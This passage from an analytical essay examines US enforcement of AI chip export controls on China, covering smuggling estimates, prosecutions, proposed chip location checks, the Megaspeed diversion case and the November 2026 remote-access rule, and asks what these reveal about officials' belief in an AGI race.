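BIS was losing other staff while it asked for more agents. At least 30% of its licensing and policy staff reportedly left in 2025. Miller & Chevalier also describe significant turnover, which, along with a long government shutdown, slowed the agency's handling of applications. Licensing and policy staff do not investigate smuggling, but investigators depend on BIS's engineers to determine whether an export needed a licence and to testify in court. The agency had 33 technical staff for this work and wanted 19 more to support the new agents.

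Congress was not responsible for these departures. Like the closure of the National Security Council's technology directorate, they fit poorly with a belief that the next few years would be decisive. But staff leave for many reasons, and the administration may not have wanted to lose these people.

The administration was still asking for more money in 2026, when it requested $450 million and another 290 enforcement agents for the following fiscal year, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

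### How many chips reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers work from court cases, news reports and online advertisements. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, but think the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

They model two routes. In one, small sellers buy chips through shell companies. Drawing on press reports and their own searches of Chinese websites, Grunewald and Fist assume that there were between 38 and 150 such sellers, each moving an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The extremes are very far apart:

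Lowest: 38 × 17 × 12 ≈ 7,800 chips a year

Highest: 150 × 1,000 × 12 = 1.8 million chips a year

In the other route, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips directly from server makers and pass some of them on to China. A computer repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain number to produce a range of totals.

As a check, Grunewald and Fist found 132 advertisements for banned chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. They give this figure little weight because some of the advertisements were probably fake and the largest deals would not be online.

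Epoch AI published a higher estimate in April 2026, covering 2024 and 2025. Its researchers listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100s' worth of computing power, and assumed that roughly a quarter of all smuggling had become public. They based that share partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They then combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of sellers in China. ChinaTalk's estimate projects the CNAS figure for 2024 forward.

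| Smuggled computing power, in H100s | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's estimate and half of Epoch AI's build on the CNAS model, so the agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Two allegations, one against Supermicro employees whom American prosecutors charged in 2026 and one against the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. No court had ruled on either allegation when Epoch AI published the list.

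If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smuggled chips provided about three times as much arithmetic speed as all the H20s China bought lawfully before they were banned, and made up about a third of China's total computing power. Smuggling mattered less in 2024 because Chinese companies were also getting a million H20s and many Huawei chips made by TSMC. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggling supplied about 10% of the training capacity and 6% of the inference capacity that China acquired that year. Smuggling grew in 2025, partly because of the H20 ban. The Financial Times found that sellers moved more than $1 billion of restricted chips in the three months after the ban.

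Dario Amodei had thought that smugglers would struggle to hide $10 billion worth of chips. The Supermicro case involves about $2.5 billion of servers, which works out to roughly $18,000 for each H100's worth of computing power. At that price, Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled over two years comes to about $12 billion. A government with a race motive should have worried most about this kind of bulk smuggling.

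### Prosecutions and the H200

In February 2025, Singapore charged three people over servers worth $390 million, the largest case to reach court by the end of that year. They had shipped the servers to Malaysia, and prosecutors accused them of misrepresenting the final destination. Epoch AI lists two diversions that total $390 million and about 15,600 chips.

The American cases were smaller. Epoch AI lists about 1,600 H100s for ALX Solutions and 400 A100s for Janford Realtor. In the case prosecutors named Operation Gatekeeper, it counts 1,776 H100s that probably reached China. Together they equal about 3,500 H100s in computing power, or half a per cent of Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling. Slow investigations explain some of the difference. BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the suspected front company long before prosecutors announced charges.

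The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, with the help of more than $50 million in transfers from China. Agents also arrested two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. According to prosecutors, Gong's workers removed Nvidia's labels in American warehouses, replaced them with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as ordinary computer parts.

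The department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day that Trump approved H200 sales to China. The Wire China (2026) notes that the controversy over Trump's decision overshadowed the announcement. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in charge, called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority" and said that "the country that controls AI technology will control the future". The H200 was one of the chips in the case, but Trump talked about American jobs and taxpayers when he announced the sales.

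There was no legal contradiction, because selling an H200 without a licence was still a crime. The timing was probably a coincidence, since Hsu had pleaded guilty two months earlier and agents had made the last arrest on 3 December. Ganjei's statement is close to the argument for a race to AI supremacy, but he had no say over chip policy and, as a prosecutor, had good reason to make the case sound important. The president, who decided the policy, gave no sign of agreeing with the statement.

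For much of 2025, Nvidia denied that chip smuggling was a problem. An opinion piece in CyberScoop quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Singapore's prosecutors disagreed. Nvidia may not have known about most of the smuggling, since chips are often resold several times before they are smuggled. It told reporters that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Even so, Nvidia had a reason to deny the smuggling, because proof that it went through Malaysia or Singapore could lead the US government to restrict sales there.

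### Checking where a chip is

A location check could reveal much of this smuggling without sending an officer to Malaysia. Grunewald and Fist propose the method BIS had suggested in the diffusion framework, in which a trusted server times a chip's reply. A signal cannot travel more than about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within five thousandths of a second, it can be at most:

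300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometres away

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least about 17 milliseconds to reply to a signal from Singapore. A slow reply does not prove that a chip was smuggled, because the network may just be busy. A smuggler can also disconnect a chip, but Nvidia would then know which chips had stopped replying and who had bought them.

Nvidia could add location checks to existing chips with a software update. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would have made these checks compulsory within six months. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, supported the bill. Grunewald and Fist argue that BIS could act without Congress by making regular checks a condition of export licences. They also suggest requiring companies to report any transfer of more than 100 controlled chips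 abroad, which BIS could do with its existing budget.

Trump's AI Action Plan also recommended location checks, but Beijing's questions about the H20's security showed that such features could put off Chinese buyers. An administration that wanted Chinese companies to buy licensed chips therefore had a reason to hesitate over the checks.

In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee also urged BIS to pay rewards to people who report illegal chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). A similar programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has paid informants more than $2.2 billion from penalties the agency collected.

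### Whether weak enforcement means weak belief

Congress kept BIS's budget below what both presidents requested, so the requests are better evidence of what each White House believed than the amounts BIS received. Biden requested only nine more enforcement positions in the two budgets after the first chip rule, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that computing power would soon decide an AGI race.

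Biden's officials had some excuses. Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle before the October 2023 rule, so the March 2024 budget request was the only one that could have responded to large-scale smuggling. A June 2023 agreement with Congress had also capped most domestic spending. Departments prepared the budget requests, not the National Security Council staff who had designed the controls. BIS was also poorly placed to argue for more staff. GAO found that the agency had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016 and could not produce the model behind its latest estimate of how many people it needed.

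But the government could move quickly in an emergency. Less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Congress gave BIS an extra $22 million, and the agency created 57 temporary positions. BIS received no such extra money after the chip rules of 2022 and 2023. The Biden administration and Congress seem to have treated chip smuggling as less urgent than the war. That is understandable, but they probably would not have done so if they had thought AGI was three years away.

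American chips kept reaching Russia even though Washington plainly wanted to keep them from the Russian army. Customs data that Grunewald and Fist cite show shipments of American chips from China to Russia rising from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022. The amount of smuggling is therefore poor evidence of how much a government cares about stopping it, and the government's effort to stop it is somewhat better evidence.

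Trump's administration asked for 25 times as many new enforcement positions in one year as Biden's had in two, so by that standard it cared a great deal. But almost any motive could explain this request. A government that wants to trade chips for concessions first has to enforce the ban well enough that the other side wants it lifted. One that charges for licences, as Trump's did, needs to stop smuggling because a company that can easily smuggle an H200 has no reason to pay for permission to import one.

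Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also told Congress in 2026 that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Mollenkamp's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. BIS had made a similar argument in its 2025 request, citing average penalties of more than $3.3 million a year for each agent since 2012. Two very large cases, against ZTE and the hard-drive maker Seagate, account for much of that average. In fiscal 2024, civil penalties and criminal fines came to about $11.5 million, or $77,000 for each investigator, which would not cover an agent's costs.

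## Suspected diversion through Southeast Asia and the November 2026 rule

In November 2026 the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' use of rented American chips abroad. Critics had pointed out this gap in the export controls in 2022. By the time of the rule, Trump's cabinet had been arguing for about six months over whether to act against companies like Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

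### What Megaspeed is suspected of

American officials suspect that some of the Nvidia chips Megaspeed bought for its data centres went to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (CNA, 2026) describes her as Megaspeed's controlling shareholder, but Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that she was "not as important" there as she claimed.

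Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Jensen Huang later told senators that when Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres, it got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look inside some of the boxes. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cutoff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The chips could have come through resellers, so Nvidia may still have kept to its decision.

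None of this proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang said in his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), that he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips or that Alice Huang was a spy, and that he had never given her confidential information.

The government knew at least part of this by May 2026, when a highly classified memo warning about the relationship reached Trump and other officials. By mid-May, BIS had approved the sale of about 880,000 AI chips to China.

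### The argument in the Oval Office

*Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), an Axios article of 11 November based on interviews with six senior sources, gives the best account of what happened next. It reports that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and on 5 November. After the May memo, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, to act. According to one source, Lutnick and Kessler refused.

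On 5 November, Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over the delay. Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer sided with Bessent. Lutnick said he needed to check with the president, so the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Lutnick warned Trump that the restrictions "will start a trade war with China", and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump called Elon Musk, who backed the restrictions. Trump then told the group to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back".

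Commerce's spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. The sources were anonymous, some knew of the discussions only secondhand, and those Caputo and Curi quote were plainly annoyed with Lutnick. The sources' accounts may have made him look more obstructive than he was.

Even so, this is unusually direct evidence of motives. Most accounts of the earlier decisions come from public justifications, or from officials recalling their own foresight years later. Here, sources described an argument within a week after it happened, and the officials involved had to choose between a security measure and the trade truce. Lutnick's reported objection concerned relations with Beijing rather than whether the restrictions would work.

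BIS's announcement supports the account. In it, BIS credits the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and an agency has little reason to say publicly that others wrote its rule unless it wants to distance itself from the result. The Treasury had also reversed its position since 2022, when its officials were the strongest opponents of Biden's chip controls.

The quarrel is weaker evidence about AGI motives. The sources say Bessent's side argued about Megaspeed and China's behaviour, and nobody in the account mentions a deadline for winning an AI race. Trump's conduct is hard to reconcile with a belief that the next few years will be decisive. He approved action in May, but BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November. A president who thought he was in a short race would probably have checked during those six months whether his department had acted.

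Lutnick's motives are also uncertain. In 2025 he advised Trump against selling Blackwell chips to China, so he did not oppose every restriction. He may have wanted to protect the truce. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that critics ask whether his friendship with Huang and his ties to Chinese companies weakened his oversight. The critics have not shown that either affected his decisions.

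### A licence to rent out chips

BIS announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips could rent thousands of them in Malaysia. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

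The new rule gets around that decision by controlling the chips. A seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other countries under US arms embargoes, or to their subsidiaries. A data centre that takes on such customers later must get a licence itself, and one that already served them has until 17 February 2027 to do so.

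The 2026 rule also weakens one excuse for the Biden administration's decision not to restrict rented computing in 2022, that export law might not cover it. BIS based the rule on a 2018 act that Biden's officials could also have used, so unless a court strikes the rule down, they could have written something similar. The rule's legal basis is open to challenge, though. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals "significant but contestable".

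In chips, the threshold works out as follows:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Number that adds up to 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,400 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 760 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 330 |

The B200s would fill about 42 ordinary eight-chip servers. On 760 H100s, DeepSeek's two-month training of V3, which used 2,048 equally fast chips, would have taken:

2 × 2,048 ÷ 760 ≈ 5.4 months

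A Chinese developer can therefore still rent, without a licence, enough chips to train a model like V3, which is two years old. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on those chips would take more than four years, even at full speed.

The threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several linked to share work. A company that rents 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites stays below it. Chips spread out this way would be of little use for training one large model, but quite good for answering users' questions. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that analysts at SemiAnalysis think Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running their models abroad.

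The threshold fits a race motive better than a military one, because weapons designers could do a great deal with 760 H100s. Other rules still forbid knowingly helping weapons programmes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combines the two motives in the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS wants to make it harder for companies from hostile countries to train advanced models, citing weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, disinformation and the theft of algorithms.

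The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" many times because, according to a footnote, an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. The wording is therefore not evidence of what BIS expects from AI. The order may reflect Trump's views on AI, or only that he prefers the new name.

The rule is weaker than it first appears because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users. A company can use the same chips to train a language model, so BIS will depend on data centres to know what their customers are doing. Jake Sullivan had rejected this kind of distinction between uses as unenforceable when he defended Biden's controls.

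BIS will also judge licence applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Kessler, who runs BIS and reportedly hurried his staff to approve H200 sales, could reject or approve nearly all applications unless the other departments that review them object.

### Five countries instead of the whole world

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a German or Malaysian competitor needs one.

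The rule's reach differs greatly from that of the diffusion framework, most of which it removed:

| | Diffusion framework, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New licence requirements by country | Worldwide, with exceptions for 18 close allies | Five countries |
| Caps on a country's chips | Yes, for most countries | None |
| American cloud companies | Approved companies had to keep half their computing power at home | Exempt from the five-country requirement |
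| Computing in foreign data centres | Approved operators outside the allied group needed permission for training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more | Licence needed to provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Model weights | Controlled for the most advanced closed models | Not controlled |

Poland and India can now buy as many chips as they like, provided they don't rent large numbers of them to Chinese companies. Biden's officials had limited even operators they trusted. Trump's officials are trying to keep frontier training away from China, and are happy for everyone else to fill data centres with Nvidia chips. This policy is close to what David Sacks meant by winning the race through market share.

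But the new rule is much stricter for Chinese companies. The framework would have let them rent tens of thousands of chips from an approved operator, as long as they did not train one of the very largest models.

An administration that cared only about Nvidia's sales would not have issued the rule, which has already cost American companies and their customers a good deal. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since it came out. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

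BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy. With this warning, the administration is also using trade to support the chip controls, which it used in 2025 to get better trade terms.

Lutnick's fear of a trade war had some basis. On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Beijing could easily retaliate by letting its suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth controls expire on 10 January 2027.

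### The blacklisting and the Senate hearing

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List hours after Nvidia reinstated Huang. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the filing, which cites a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS can list a company on that basis without proving that the company diverted anything.

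Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after House members had questioned him for more than 11 hours. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but he told the committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law, and said it had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips.

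He was probably right about the smuggling. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If they provide as much computing power per watt as the world's average AI chip, they are equivalent to about 2 million H100s, three times Epoch AI's central estimate for chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and older chips would provide less computing power for the same electricity.

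The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, came closer to stating a race motive than anyone in the administration had. "There will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence," he said, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). He added that the race was "not simply about market share", which contradicts Sacks's definition of winning. Scott wanted American dominance "for generations to come". But he did not mention AGI or say when the race would end, so it is unclear whether he thought time was short.

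Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted strict controls for other reasons. She accused Huang of putting profit before security and said that nobody should let the Chinese military use American AI against the United States. She also wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", which someone trying to reach AGI first would be unlikely to want. Bipartisan support for keeping chips from China is therefore weak evidence of how many senators believe in a race.

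Huang also told the senators that America "must win the global AI competition". By winning, he meant that the world should run on American technology while the United States got the best chips first and more of them than any other country, which was compatible with Nvidia selling to almost anyone.

### Scandal, Congress or a change of mind

The scandal seems to explain the timing of the BIS rule better than its content. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) connects the rule to Huang's resignation, which had increased concern about rented chips in Southeast Asia. But Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported in August that the administration was already considering a rule on remote access, and Trump had by then approved action against diversion at least once. BIS could hardly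 have written a 132-page rule in the few days after the resignation. The scandal probably made further delay too embarrassing for Lutnick.

Johnson notes that agencies facing emergencies often issue interim final rules, which take effect before the public can comment. The use of one here is weak evidence of urgency, because BIS does not have to consult the public before issuing export rules.

Congress added to the pressure. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight at the time of the rule, and a related bill was pending in the Senate. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats then demanded records of how officials had handled the diversion inquiry. But complaints from Congress alone probably would not have produced the rule, because members of both parties had complained about chip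 sales to China since 2025 without stopping the H20 or H200 decisions.

Some evidence suggests that officials had also become more worried about AI itself. In June 2026 the administration restricted access to Anthropic's most powerful models, and the officials who wanted the remote-access rule may have had such models in mind. But in the months before the rule, Kessler was still speeding up sales of H200s. Each of his 75,000-chip licences covered about 100 times as much computing power as the new rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. If the government had come to believe that the window in an AGI race was closing, it would have stopped those sales first.

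In July 2025 Bessent called the H20 "a negotiating chip", and 16 months later he was willing to risk a trade war to stop diversion. He may have changed his mind about AI, or the intelligence about Alice Huang may have alarmed him. He could also have seen chips as a bargaining tool throughout, since Washington gets nothing in return for chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent. Trump had kept Blackwell out of the talks in Busan, but Beijing had less reason to offer anything for it while Chinese companies could rent it in Malaysia.

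The next few months should help distinguish these explanations. If the administration relaxes the rule in exchange for an extension of the truce in January, bargaining will look more likely. If it refuses most licences after 17 February and also stops approving H200s, the case that its officials have changed their minds about AI will be much stronger.
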